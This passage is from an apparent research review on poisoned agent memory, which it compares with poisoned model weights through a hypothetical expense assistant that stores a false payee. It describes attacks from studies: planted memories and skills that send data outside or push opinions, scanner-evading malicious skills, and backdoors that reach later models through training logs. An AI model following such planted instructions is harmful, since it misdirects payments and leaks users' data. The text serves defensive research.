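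The tests in which simple deletion failed continued the session where the agent had received the information, so the text was still in its context. If an operator deletes an entry and opens a new session, the context starts empty, and any remaining harm depends on what else the agent has written to memory.

### Summaries and skills that outlive their source

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) test this situation in *AfterDeleteBench*. They gave each of 200 invented users a secret code, let the memory system build a summary, and deleted the record that stated the code. They also put a matching set of users through the same steps without mentioning a code. When asked once for the code, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave it correctly for 68% of the exposed users and none of the others. The figure was 64% for a second set of 200 users with unfamiliar wording and types of code.

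This is less surprising than it sounds, because the benchmark's "summary" was the records joined word for word, so deleting the record left a complete copy in the summary. When the memory held separate records and no summary, the model never recovered the code.

In a harder test, no complete copy of the code remained. Its three parts were in separate entries, and a public rule gave their order. Three models reassembled the code for 62% to 99% of users. When the researchers left out one part, no model recovered the full code, but the models still revealed the other two parts in at least 66% of cases. A false payee could survive deletion in a similar way if one entry held the company's name and another held the instruction to use it.

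Deleted information can also be written back into memory. When Saleh and colleagues let the memory store save the code Qwen had recovered, a new session reproduced it in 76 of 76 cases, compared with 64 of 76 when they blocked the save. Saving the code made no consistent difference with the other two models, Mistral and Phi-3.

Commercial products have similar gaps. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows ChatGPT bringing up a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but mentioned it again later, because the fact was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user could delete the messages that named Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed the city. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

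Skills can also outlast the records they came from. *SkillJack* tested this with 65 records of past tasks in which a harmful action looked routine, such as sending data outside the company as a "backup". An agent extracted skills from the records. Over 25 tasks, it selected a skill judged harmful by the paper's detectors in 10 tasks before the records were deleted and 8 afterwards. The paper's headline figure, that 80% of the attacks survive deletion, is the ratio of those counts. Deleting the records did not change the skill library, so the drop from 10 to 8 may be chance variation in which skills the model selected. The experiment used one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and counted an attack as successful when the agent selected a harmful skill, without testing whether it would carry out the action.

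How often such skills form is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tried the SkillJack attack on the two systems they used for SkillPoison. The complete harmful behaviour got into a skill in three of nine attempts with Trace2Skill and in none of nine with AutoSkill.

A poisoned skill may also be harder to find than the record it came from. In the SkillJack tests, a language model judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that one system extracted from them. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, since each record produced about four skills, some of which may have been harmless. But harmless-looking labels did help hide the skills. In a sample of 30, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only their content and 10.0% when it also saw their names and descriptions.

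Marking a record as revoked can also fail because the mark never reaches the application. Shen and colleagues found that the system Zep recorded some revocations but left them out of its search results, so an application could not filter out the old rules. With another system, mem0, turning off the filter for expired records led to unsafe actions in 39 of 81 combinations of scenario and model that had been safe before.

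Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks retrieved records for contradictions and withholds the older one. When dates were missing, an early version used the order of the search results to determine which record was older. In one memory system, the guard therefore withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records if it cannot determine which is older, and reports the conflict.

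### Following the Harbor Clearing rule

Suppose the expense assistant stores the Harbor Clearing entry on Monday. On Friday it condenses the week's entries into a summary, which also notes that the Lyon report is due. It uses the summary to write a rule for preparing expense reports. The following Tuesday it prepares a report under that rule, and a colleague pays Harbor Clearing. An auditor then finds Monday's entry.

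A dependency graph has an arrow from each item to everything that the model wrote with that item in its context. Here the chain is

entry → summary → rule → report → payment,

where the last arrow stands for the colleague's action. For a message m, Ohrimenko defines the set to delete as

Dep(m) = {m} together with Dep(m′) for every m′ written with m in its context.

Applying this definition repeatedly follows the arrows to the end of the chain.

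| What the operator does | Monday's entry | Friday's summary | The rule | The payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the entry | Gone | Stays | Stays | Stands |
| Deletes text similar to the entry | Gone | Gone if the wording is close enough | Gone if the wording is close enough | Stands |
| Deletes everything in Dep(entry) | Gone | Gone, along with the Lyon deadline | Gone | Stands |
| Deletes Dep(entry) and rebuilds from the other entries | Gone | Rebuilt with the Lyon deadline | Rebuilt from clean material, if at all | Stands |

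Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM around this definition and tested it with two small OpenAI models. Each of 100 invented people stated ten facts and then asked for one to be deleted. When a model had the whole conversation in its context and was told to remove the fact, it still answered questions about it correctly at least 96% of the time. With DeLLM, that rate fell to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% for models with no memory, and answers about other facts stayed correct. Deleting by similarity removed the fact as thoroughly as DeLLM did only when it also deleted so much else that only 25.8% of answers about the remaining facts were correct.

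When a summary combines good and bad sources, rebuilding it from the good ones is better. When Saleh and colleagues did this in the tests where deletion had failed, no model recovered a code. But the benchmark kept a complete record of the entries each summary came from, and a real system may not have one.

The system in Wang and colleagues' *Agentic Unlearning* deletes derived items that rest only on the unwanted records, keeps those that other records also support, and marks affected reflections as outdated. This compromise preserves useful information, but it could also preserve poison. If one genuine invoice mentioned Harbor Clearing, the company's entry in the agent's knowledge graph would survive.

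The researchers tested their system on a medical agent with 2,000 memory entries. Across three sets of questions, the memory's accuracy on material to be forgotten fell from 68–84% to 14–30%, while its accuracy on other material changed by at most two percentage points. In a separate comparison, the whole agent correctly answered 88.3% of questions about the material to be forgotten after simple deletion, and 72.0% after the researchers rebuilt the memory from the records they wanted to keep. They report 71.3% for their own system. However, this comparison is labelled as covering 100 forgotten items, and the figure is identical to one from their test with 1,000, so it can't establish that their system works as well as a rebuild.

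None of these methods recovers the money. Yao and colleagues exclude completed outside actions from their guarantee, and their system only simulates consequential actions during a replay so that the agent does not pay twice. Exact removal can also cause new errors after a payment. An assistant restored to the state it would have had without the poison might have a record that Northstar was paid, or no record of any payment, and might then pay again or fail to try to recover the lost money. The operator would have to add a true record of what happened, including the name Harbor Clearing.

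### Influence that the graph misses

A dependency graph, like a taint mark, tracks a memory entry even after the model paraphrases it. For example, it would link the Harbor Clearing entry to a later instruction to "use the usual clearing company", which a search for the company's name would miss.

The link breaks when the influence passes through something the graph does not record. Suppose the user reads the poisoned report and tells the assistant, "Keep using last month's payee." Because the user wrote this message, the graph treats it as a new source, with no arrow from Monday's entry. If the assistant stores it, the false default survives the deletion and carries the user's own authority. Ohrimenko gives a similar example from privacy, in which a user says they live in Paris and separately says they run beside the Seine. The graph has no link between the two messages, so deleting the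 first leaves a strong clue to the same fact.

Replay has this problem too. Yao and colleagues assume that all later inputs would have been the same without the unwanted information. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for people, who might have written something else if the agent had answered differently. A replay would include the user's instruction about last month's payee, which the user would never have given without the attack.

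Adding more arrows can make a deletion spread too far. A chatbot normally has the previous exchange in its context, so every message depends on the one before it, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it. Ohrimenko limits this by giving the model at most five relevant past messages for each reply. Compared with giving the model the whole conversation, this reduced accuracy by five to seven percentage points on one set of conversations but raised it by two to 21 points on another. A more selective graph would record only the messages that influenced each reply, but that would require a reliable way to tell which parts of its context a model used. A method that looked for shared wording would miss the paraphrases that matter here.

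### Tests for leaks and tests for behaviour

Much of the evidence on deletion comes from privacy research, which tests whether a system can still reveal deleted information. A security test must check whether the agent behaves as it would have without the poison. For the expense assistant, a privacy test would check whether it can still produce the name Harbor Clearing, while a security test would check whether it names Northstar in the next report.

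Yao and colleagues found that deleting a memory record can leave its effect on an agent's choices in place. In 30 episodes, a user told the agent to avoid a provider and later withdrew the preference. The agent then chose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. Agents that had never received the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the memory record or told the agent to forget, it avoided the provider every time. Removing the source text but keeping what the agent had derived from it lowered the rate only to 80%, while selective replay brought it back to 32%. None of the agents mentioned the preference, so every method would have passed a test for leaked text.

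Unlearning can also fail to remove the effects of poison from a model's weights. The methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested had passed privacy tests but still left the poison working.

Leak tests can also miss leaks because of scoring errors. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring program expected a different answer format from the one they had requested. It gave Mistral and Phi-3 a score of zero for recovered codes, although the correct code was in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's.

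An agent can also fail a privacy test while behaving safely. In Leong's experiments, some models kept the attacker's address only inside a security warning. A search for the address would find it, but the warning is useful to the agent. Exact removal would delete the warning too, because the agent would never have written it without the attack. The agent might then accept the same memo if it arrived again. An operator may therefore want the agent to keep a record that the content was malicious, while someone who wants their home address deleted would not want a record kept.

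### Where memory is easier to repair

Poisoned memory is clearly easier to repair than poisoned weights when an agent stores records separately and has not yet acted on the bad one or derived anything from it. Deleting that record then restores the state the agent would have had without it, with almost no work, as in AfterDeleteBench's tests without summaries. Weights have no comparable fix. Memory's advantage is smaller but still large when the agent has built summaries and skills and recorded their sources. The operator can rebuild those items or replay part of a session, while removing the poison exactly from a model can require repeating the training run.

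A model also rarely regenerates deleted poison from its weights. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may regenerate deleted information from its training and store it again. In one of their tests, cleaning the memory but leaving the weights alone reduced accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to forget only from 89.3% to 85.7%. But those questions came from medical exams, and the model had trained on similar material. The Harbor Clearing rule was never in the training data, so the model can't regenerate it that way.

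The advantage shrinks when the agent has consolidated its experiences without recording their sources, because the operator then has to judge each summary and skill by its content. In the SkillJack tests, a judge missed most of the poisoned skills. An operator who finds only some of the poisoned entries faces much the same problem as one who retrains a model on partly cleaned data. In MemForm's Path cases, there was no false record to delete, because the false rules came from the order of true records. The operator would have to discard the rule and consolidate the records again, preferably all at once.

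As a last resort, an operator can erase the whole memory and keep the model, which costs far less than training a new one. But this also erases everything useful the agent has learned while in use, and that loss is greater the longer the agent has been running.

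## How far the effect spreads: other tasks, other users and later models

Erasing a poisoned memory cleans only that agent, and by then the poison may have affected tasks the attacker never thought of, other people's agents, and new models trained on the agent's records. Poisoned weights reach everyone who uses the model, and the evidence supports the expectation that they harm more users than a poisoned note in a private store. The evidence that they affect more tasks is less clear.

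### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A model trained on one kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations of dangerous sports. An expense assistant trained on misdirected payments might therefore give reckless health advice as well as pay the wrong company.

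The damage is uneven, though. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested 12 combinations of open model and harmful training set on 822 requests that people had sent to chatbots, all of which a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's internal activity on each request and measured how far that activity was from the average for the training examples. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful as this distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.73. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 requests, so a single answer is harder to predict than this figure implies. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice also cut the misalignment by about half.

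According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment from fine-tuning spreads more evenly across subjects than across types of task. Models trained to be bad tutors misbehaved as tutors in many subjects, and more than models trained to write bad critiques did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the whole effect as more brittle than earlier studies implied. Training on a few examples of good behavior seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the improvement came from a difference in the length of the training answers.

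### The same effect from text in the context

Bad examples can have a similar effect without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice into the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it 64 other questions. They presented the same words either as a series of model answers, with a space at the end for the next one, or as extracts from documents to consult.

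The model answers made Gemini's responses misaligned far more often than the documents did, by 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sport. With the documents, fewer than 1% of its responses were misaligned. The gap was almost as wide on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. With the model answers, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's existing social support, whereas with the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

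The effect depended on whether Gemini treated the harmful text as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues told it to continue in the style of the financial documents, misaligned answers rose from none to 68%. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained sensible advice. The effect also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 continued harmful answers that appeared as its own earlier turns but largely ignored them when they appeared as the output of a tool. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, the presentation made no difference.

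For an agent, this makes experience memory riskier than factual memory, because a record of what the agent did last time looks like an example to follow. Liu and colleagues warn that replayed records of an assistant's actions can work as a policy. But their results are less alarming in the test closest to agent memory, where a system retrieved eight documents at a time from a collection that was half harmful. When Gemini treated the documents as evidence, it gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of questions on the same subject for finance and 2.6% for sport, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% when it was instructed to continue them. On the full set of general questions, the retrieved financial advice produced misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple tests.

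When Li and colleagues gave models an evil persona with a prompt instead of fine-tuning, the harmfulness of the answers showed no trend with distance. Text in the context can thus affect requests more evenly than training does, which is the reverse of the expected contrast. Neither team planted such a persona in an agent's memory, but a file that an agent loads at the start of every session has much the same position as a system prompt.

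### Which later requests a planted memory affects

Most attacks on memory plant something narrower than a persona. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied documents that lead an assistant to store a false memory about its user. Half of the memories concerned the user's beliefs, preferences or personal circumstances, and half were instructions for how the agent should do its work, such as uploading finished files to an outside address. They then gave six models new requests, some on the subject of the planted memory and some on other subjects.

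| Planted memory | Later request | A memory manager retrieves it | The model uses it once it is in the context | The whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, preference or attribute | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41–74% |
| Belief, preference or attribute | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1% |
| Instruction for the agent's work | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3–66% |
| Instruction for the agent's work | Unrelated | 13–19% | 6–17% | 0–5% |

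The last column covers five of the models and includes the first step, in which the assistant has to store the memory. The 3% is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored instructions for its work.

The attack is weaker when the user's request is unrelated to the planted memory, because the agent seldom retrieves the memory and seldom acts on it when it does. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the second effect to how models personalize their help. A planted preference looks like useful background when the user asks about its subject, so the model can follow it and still seem to be doing what the user wanted, but the preference is irrelevant to requests about anything else. Their results for preferences are much higher than Xie's 6.8%, perhaps because they wrote half of their later requests to touch on the planted subject.

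The first barrier depends on the search method. For the results in the table, a separate language model decided which memories were relevant. When the team instead used an ordinary similarity search that always returned the five closest of 40 to 60 memories, the search returned the planted work instructions for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests. Most requests to an agent ask it to finish some piece of work, so they tend to sound alike, and the planted instructions sounded similar too.

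With this kind of search, the estimated success rate of a single attack text on unrelated requests reached 27.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that Gemini would use the instruction in 41.7% of the cases where the search retrieved it. That rate comes from only 12 cases, all of which the memory manager had already selected as relevant. When Pulipaka and colleagues put every stored memory into the context, so that retrieval could not fail, the attack succeeded on 7% of unrelated requests with Gemini and at most 11% with any model.

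A model that disregards a planted memory usually doesn't report it. Claude refused openly in 49 of the 134 agent tasks where it did not act on the instruction, but each of the other models did so at most 12 times and otherwise continued the task. An unreported memory stays in the store until the user asks about its subject.

### Poison over a long series of tasks

*MemoryDojo* tests how a single poisoned tool result affects an agent over many later sessions. The agent runs GPT-5.6-Luna with one of five memory systems and carries out office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, one per session. The score is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending money to a particular account.

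When all the tasks came from one domain, ordinary poison affected 8% to 21% of them, depending on the memory system. Poison text tuned to each system affected 9% to 46%. The team then mixed the domains, and in a further test also filled the memory beforehand with about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Tasks in the attack's own domain | Tasks in other domains | All later tasks, memory empty at the start | All later tasks, memory already filled |
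|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Retrieval explains only part of the drop between domains. A-MEM retrieved the poison in 82% of tasks inside the attack's domain and 66% of tasks outside it, but the agent acted on the poison much less often outside it. As in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, much of the protection came from the model itself.

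Filling the memory first helped every system. Letta improved most, going from the worst result to no successful attacks. It keeps a block of core memory in view in every session, and when its memory started empty, the poison often got into that block and stayed there. *MemoryDojo* suggests that existing memories affected what Letta promoted to the block and how it summarized new material. Low rates per task can still add up over a long series. With Memora's memory already filled, the agent acted on the poison in 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the series.

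Poison can also multiply inside the memory store. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, which also contains the instruction. With the tuned attacks, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included an entry that a later session had written or changed.

In all these tests, however, the agent repeats the act that the attacker chose, such as sending the same email or paying the same account, while doing a different job. A model with emergent misalignment, by contrast, produces new kinds of bad behaviour that nobody asked for. The experiments don't measure the two kinds of spread on a common scale, but they suggest that a planted instruction mostly affects behaviour related to its subject, while harmful examples, whether used in training or placed in the context, can change a model's behaviour more broadly.

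### Private memories, shared stores and common weights

A poisoned model can affect anyone who uses it, but a poisoned private memory affects only one user. If the Harbor Clearing rule is stored in one accountant's assistant, it won't affect the accountant in the next office unless the two share a memory store, as the users in MINJA's experiments did.

An attacker can still reach many private memories by putting the poison where many agents will read it. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) describes an attack on personal agents that summarize social media for their owners. The attacker publishes a free summarizing skill and posts comments that push an opinion on some topic. The comments look ordinary and contain no instructions, but they carry a hidden statistical mark. The skill includes an instruction to remember comments with that mark. When the owner later asks about the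 topic, the agent recalls the comments and leans towards the attacker's view.

In a simulated social network, the attack worked in at least 96% of tests with six smaller models. With GPT-5.5, it worked in 91% of tests on two of the four kinds of task, and less strongly on the others. Eight scanners for malicious skills did not flag the skill, because the skill itself contained no harmful code or opinion. The attack reaches only people who install the skill, and it has to poison each memory separately. But each poisoned memory must then be repaired separately, whereas the maker of a poisoned model can withdraw one set of weights.

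Agents may also pass poison to one another. Seo and colleagues cite two studies of this. In one, a malicious prompt copies itself between connected agents. In the other, "infected" agents persuade others to write a goal into their own memories, so the poison passes between private memories through conversation, without a shared store.

### Demonstrations and real use

Most of what is known about attacks on deployed assistants comes from researchers. The security researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions in the long-term memories of ChatGPT and Gemini. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in October 2025 that a malicious web page could do the same to an AI agent. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. They picked these attacks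 from ones that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the rates show that the products were vulnerable but don't measure how often a new attack would work.

Microsoft's security researchers come closer to reporting real use. In February 2026 they published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on the rise of what they call AI recommendation poisoning, in which someone plants a lasting recommendation in an assistant's memory. *MemoryDojo* cites it as threat intelligence, along with Unit 42's report and one from the company Socket about a campaign that spread cryptocurrency-stealing code through 34 software packages. A planted recommendation can benefit the attacker without causing a dramatic failure. In laboratory tests, this kind of memory also influenced models' conversations most often. Pulipaka and colleagues found that promotions of a product or brand influenced 41.5%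 of conversations, compared with 28.0% for attempts to align the user with a political position, averaged over the six models and over related and unrelated requests.

### When an agent's records train the next model

Developers often train new agents on records of what earlier ones did. They have a strong "teacher" model use websites and tools, keep the successful runs, and fine-tune a smaller "student" model on them. An injection that works on the teacher can then become training data, even though the attacker never edits the dataset.

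In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this by hiding instructions in web pages and tool results. The instructions told the agent to send private user data to an outside server. The poisoned steps made up 2.3% of the web-browsing data and 5% of the tool-use data. The web-browsing records also had to get past two language models that labelled and graded the runs. After training on the records, the student models followed the same hidden instructions 92% of the time on the web, up from 41%, and 100% of the time with tools, up from 17%.

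The researchers ask whether this is simply prompt injection, since the student still has to read the malicious text before it misbehaves. They answer with the rise from 17% to 100%: the student's tendency to obey the text is now in its weights, and the text works as a backdoor trigger. Training also raised the students' task success from 23% to 44% with tools and from under 1% to 16% on the web, so a developer who looked only at performance would have seen no sign of a problem.

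In a related experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor directly in the training data, and later reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove it. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, and the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data. Screening the data was not enough either, because the best filter caught 69% of the poisoned web examples and left more than the roughly 225 that the attack needed to have any effect.

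A poisoned memory could supply this many examples. In the tests with tools, 40 directly poisoned examples had no effect, but 100 made the attack succeed 97% of the time. Suppose the Harbor Clearing rule shapes 100 expense summaries before anyone notices it, and the company trains its next assistant on logs of completed work. This ordinary reuse of logs would be enough to turn one memory entry into 100 orderly, complete training examples, and deleting the entry afterward wouldn't change the new model. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test poisoned memories, and a model may need more or fewer examples to learn a wrong payee than to learn their backdoor.

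### Training through user feedback

Ordinary users can also influence later models when a company trains on their ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who can only write prompts and press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it chooses the false one. The model writes the text itself, so the attacker doesn't have to insert any.

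The experiments used 2,000 feedback examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and mainly one open model with 7 billion parameters. The false statements were about an imaginary animal, financial news and computer code. After training, the model chose the false description of the animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as in Souly's pretraining experiments. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any poisoning.

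These results are weaker than they look, because the model rarely repeated the falsehoods in its own words. When asked an open question about the animal or the news, it usually answered as it had before the attack. Even when Hillel and colleagues raised the poison to 5,000 examples out of 10,000, only 16% of open answers contained the false claim. The attack had more effect on code. It taught the model to skip a security check when connecting to a website, and the model did so in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily make a model favor something it can already do than teach it a new fact. They also regard the attack as independent of the training method, but with a second method the poisoned answers appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones.

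Memory seems to have the opposite weakness. In Xie's tests, it was easiest to get an agent to use a planted fact and hardest to get it to use a planted preference. An attacker who wanted the assistant to name Harbor Clearing next week would do better to poison its memory. If the goal were to make every future assistant skip a check on new payees, the attacker might do better to use the feedback button.

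## Testing and correcting agents that change after release

Even without poisoning, ordinary use changes an agent, so the agent a company relies on may behave differently from the one its developer tested. Both can use the same model, but stored memories can change the results a great deal. In the experiments by Sunil and colleagues and in *MemoryDojo*, attacks were much less successful once the memory already held ordinary records, so testing with an empty memory exaggerated the danger. Such a test can also miss a danger, because an expense assistant that has never read the imported note will pass every test about payees.

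### Evaluation over a trajectory

The Oxford policy post warned that safety tests go out of date once a model's weights start changing. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) extends the warning to memory and distinguishes three levels of continual learning: in-context learning, which ends with the session; storage-based learning, which writes to an external store that later sessions can read; and parameter-based learning, which changes the weights or the agent's architecture. ChatGPT's memory and agents' saved skills are storage-based, as the Harbor Clearing rule would be.

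In their notation, a system answers an input x by drawing from the distribution

p(· | zₛ,ₜ, x),

where zₛ,ₜ is its internal state after turn t of session s, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so a test at release describes every later user's system as well. With memory, each user's copy follows its own path through possible states, and the test describes only the starting point.

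The full state is too large to compare between systems, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring a "behavioural profile" of capabilities, such as how far ahead a system can plan, and propensities, such as how readily it refuses harmful requests. Evaluators would run copies of the agent through many sessions in a sandbox, with inputs from a script, from simulated users who react to the agent's answers, or from the agent's own choices. At regular intervals they would pause the agent's learning and give it ordinary tests, because otherwise it might save the test questions and change again. They would also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how the profile will change, given the current state and the next inputs.

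An evaluator might run copies of the expense assistant for 40 sessions and expose only some of them to the imported note. After every ten sessions, the evaluator would pause and ask for reports whose correct payee is known.

Testers would have to add those questions about payees. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave individual facts, such as a customer's billing record, out of the profile because facts matter only in particular situations. An assistant could therefore keep the same scores for honesty, planning and refusals while naming the wrong company in every report. The profile is better suited to detecting a gradual loss of refusals than a single planted default.

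The paper also describes two reasons why sandbox results may not carry over to real use. First, small differences in early inputs may grow into large differences in behaviour, as they do in weather systems. MemForm gives a modest example, since reordering six true records changed what agents did, though that alone doesn't demonstrate chaos. Second, the system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, with no way to move between them in ordinary use. Yang's self-renewing page resembles this, because an agent that never visits the page shows no sign of the loop that traps agents that do. Testing can prove that such a problem exists with one bad run, but can't rule it out however many runs go well. How often either problem arises in real agents is unknown, and the paper proposes experiments to find out.

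### Bounded, readable and shared updates

The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* takes a position between the two main views. It argues that the risk depends mostly on whether the updates are bounded, whether people can read them, and whether many copies of the agent share them. An agent's updates are unbounded if it can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. All three properties are matters of degree, and weight updates can in principle be readable too. But text memories are usually easier to read, and easier to bound because an operator can remove them when the agent's behaviour has moved too far.

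According to the post, a company that offers fine-tuning can filter a customer's whole dataset before training begins, but an attacker can show a continually learning agent harmful examples one at a time, which makes the pattern much harder to detect. OEP and MemForm's Scope cases support this, since each experience in them could pass inspection alone. Text memory helps the defender somewhat, because a filter can examine what the agent kept as well as what it saw. But this works only if the filter recognizes a bad lesson, and the judge in the SkillJack tests usually didn't.

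Another argument against text memory is that if everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, it can copy them to start new agents with the same goals, without stealing any weights. The post still considers opaque memories shared by many agents more dangerous, because nobody could see a harmful goal passing through them. Sharing can also make errors easier to correct, which the post doesn't discuss. If a whole accounting department uses one memory store, a false payee reaches everyone, but an auditor has only one store to search and repair.

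### What the main measures cost

A developer can test an agent with a large invented memory, but each test then takes more resources. According to the forum post, such a memory is unlikely to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Auditing deployed agents at intervals avoids this problem but takes still more resources. The option that takes the fewest resources is to test without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over. The post cautiously predicts that this will be enough for text-based agents with sufficiently bounded updates, but the MemoryDojo and Sunil results suggest that it is not enough for measuring susceptibility to poisoning.

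Snapshots of an agent's memory make repair easier. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the entire memory at every write, so an operator can quickly restore any earlier version by its number. However, the copies take up storage. Without compression, a one-megabyte memory would take up ten gigabytes after 10,000 writes.

Suppose the operator restores the expense assistant to its state on the Sunday before it stored the Harbor Clearing entry. This removes the entry, Friday's summary and the rule, and nobody has to trace which came from which. It also removes the user's later instruction to keep using last month's payee, which a dependency graph would miss. But the assistant also loses the Lyon deadline and everything else it learned that week, so more is lost the longer the attack goes undiscovered.

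Choosing which version to restore is harder without a date. When Su and colleagues described the desired state in ordinary words, ChronoMem picked exactly the right version 20.5% of the time on one set of long conversations and 33.4% on another. A wrong choice is hard to reverse because ChronoMem discards later versions after a rollback. Still, restoring a version worked far better than leaving the memory unchanged and telling the model to answer as if it had been restored. On questions about the earlier state, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% after a rollback and 2.3% with only the instruction.

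Old snapshots also preserve information that a user has since asked the agent to delete. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent state, notes that logs nobody can alter create the same conflict. It adds that restoring an agent can do harm, because the agent may repeat a request it has already sent, such as a payment, or reuse a permission it has already used up. Only 27 of the 435 works offer any form of rollback. None reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it took.

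Quarantine acts earlier, before a note becomes a rule. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a design in which a classifier sets aside stored content that reads like an instruction, and the system requests confirmation of financial or health facts that conflict with an established pattern. The Harbor Clearing instruction could trigger both checks. If it were reworded as a plain fact, it could trigger only the second, and only if the assistant already had a history of payments to Northstar. A stricter quarantine would hold every new rule until it passed tests, as Noor and Jiang did with the security rules of a self-updating defence. This would require extra computation and delay the agent's use of good rules.

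Approving each write to memory takes the user's attention. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorization. Asking about each of those would have meant nearly 2,000 extra prompts, and people who see that many soon stop reading them. If the system asked only about high-stakes entries, such as new payees, users would have few enough to check properly.

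Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that re-testing after every update is infeasible for general-purpose agents that learn separately for each user. They suggest capping an agent's accumulated experience before its behaviour becomes unpredictable, and pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor detects trouble. The number of memory writes would be a poor measure of change, since one entry can redirect a payment while a thousand notes about meeting rooms may change nothing. Re-testing would make more sense when an agent creates a skill or adds an entry to a file that it loads in every session.

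### Where the two views lead to different measures

Both main views support most of these measures, though for partly different reasons.

| Measure | If the attack is a stored injection | If writing to memory is training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a filled memory | Show whether the agent retrieves and follows planted text among ordinary entries | Also show what the agent has learned from the ordinary entries |
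| Snapshots and rollback | Remove planted text and whatever the agent derived from it | Return the agent to an earlier stage of learning |
| Quarantine | Holds text from untrusted sources until someone clears it | Holds every new rule until it passes tests, whatever its source |
| Approval of high-stakes writes | Stops outsiders from setting payees | Helps, but a user may approve a false rule drawn from true records |
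| Re-testing after a set amount of change | Unnecessary if all the new content came from trusted sources | Necessary even then |
| Control over which experiences the agent combines, and in what order | Unnecessary | Keeps counterexamples in the sample and limits the effect of recent cases |

The last two rows make sense only if memory counts as a form of training. The evidence favours including them for agents that merge their experiences. Consolidating MemForm's records all at once nearly eliminated the ordering attack. Checking sources could not have done this, because the records were true. An agent that only files and retrieves separate entries needs these measures much less.

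### What current products let users see and delete

Several of these measures depend on people being able to inspect an agent's memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy in commercial agents, distinguishes memory that users can see from internal memory that may stay hidden. It lists seven products with long-term memory: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Replika and Mistral. The memory is on by default in all except Mistral.

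Ding and colleagues compared providers' public documentation but did not test the products. ChatGPT users can view, change and delete saved memories, turn memory off, or hold a temporary chat, but they have to delete information separately from memory, chat history, files and connected apps. Copilot users can ask what it remembers and correct or remove entries, within limits their organization sets. Claude Code keeps its memory in files that people can edit directly, with separate levels for a project, a user and an organization. These controls would let an accountant find and delete the Harbor Clearing entry, but they rarely show which sources a summary came from, what permissions applied when the agent wrote it, or how to reverse an outside action the summary influenced.

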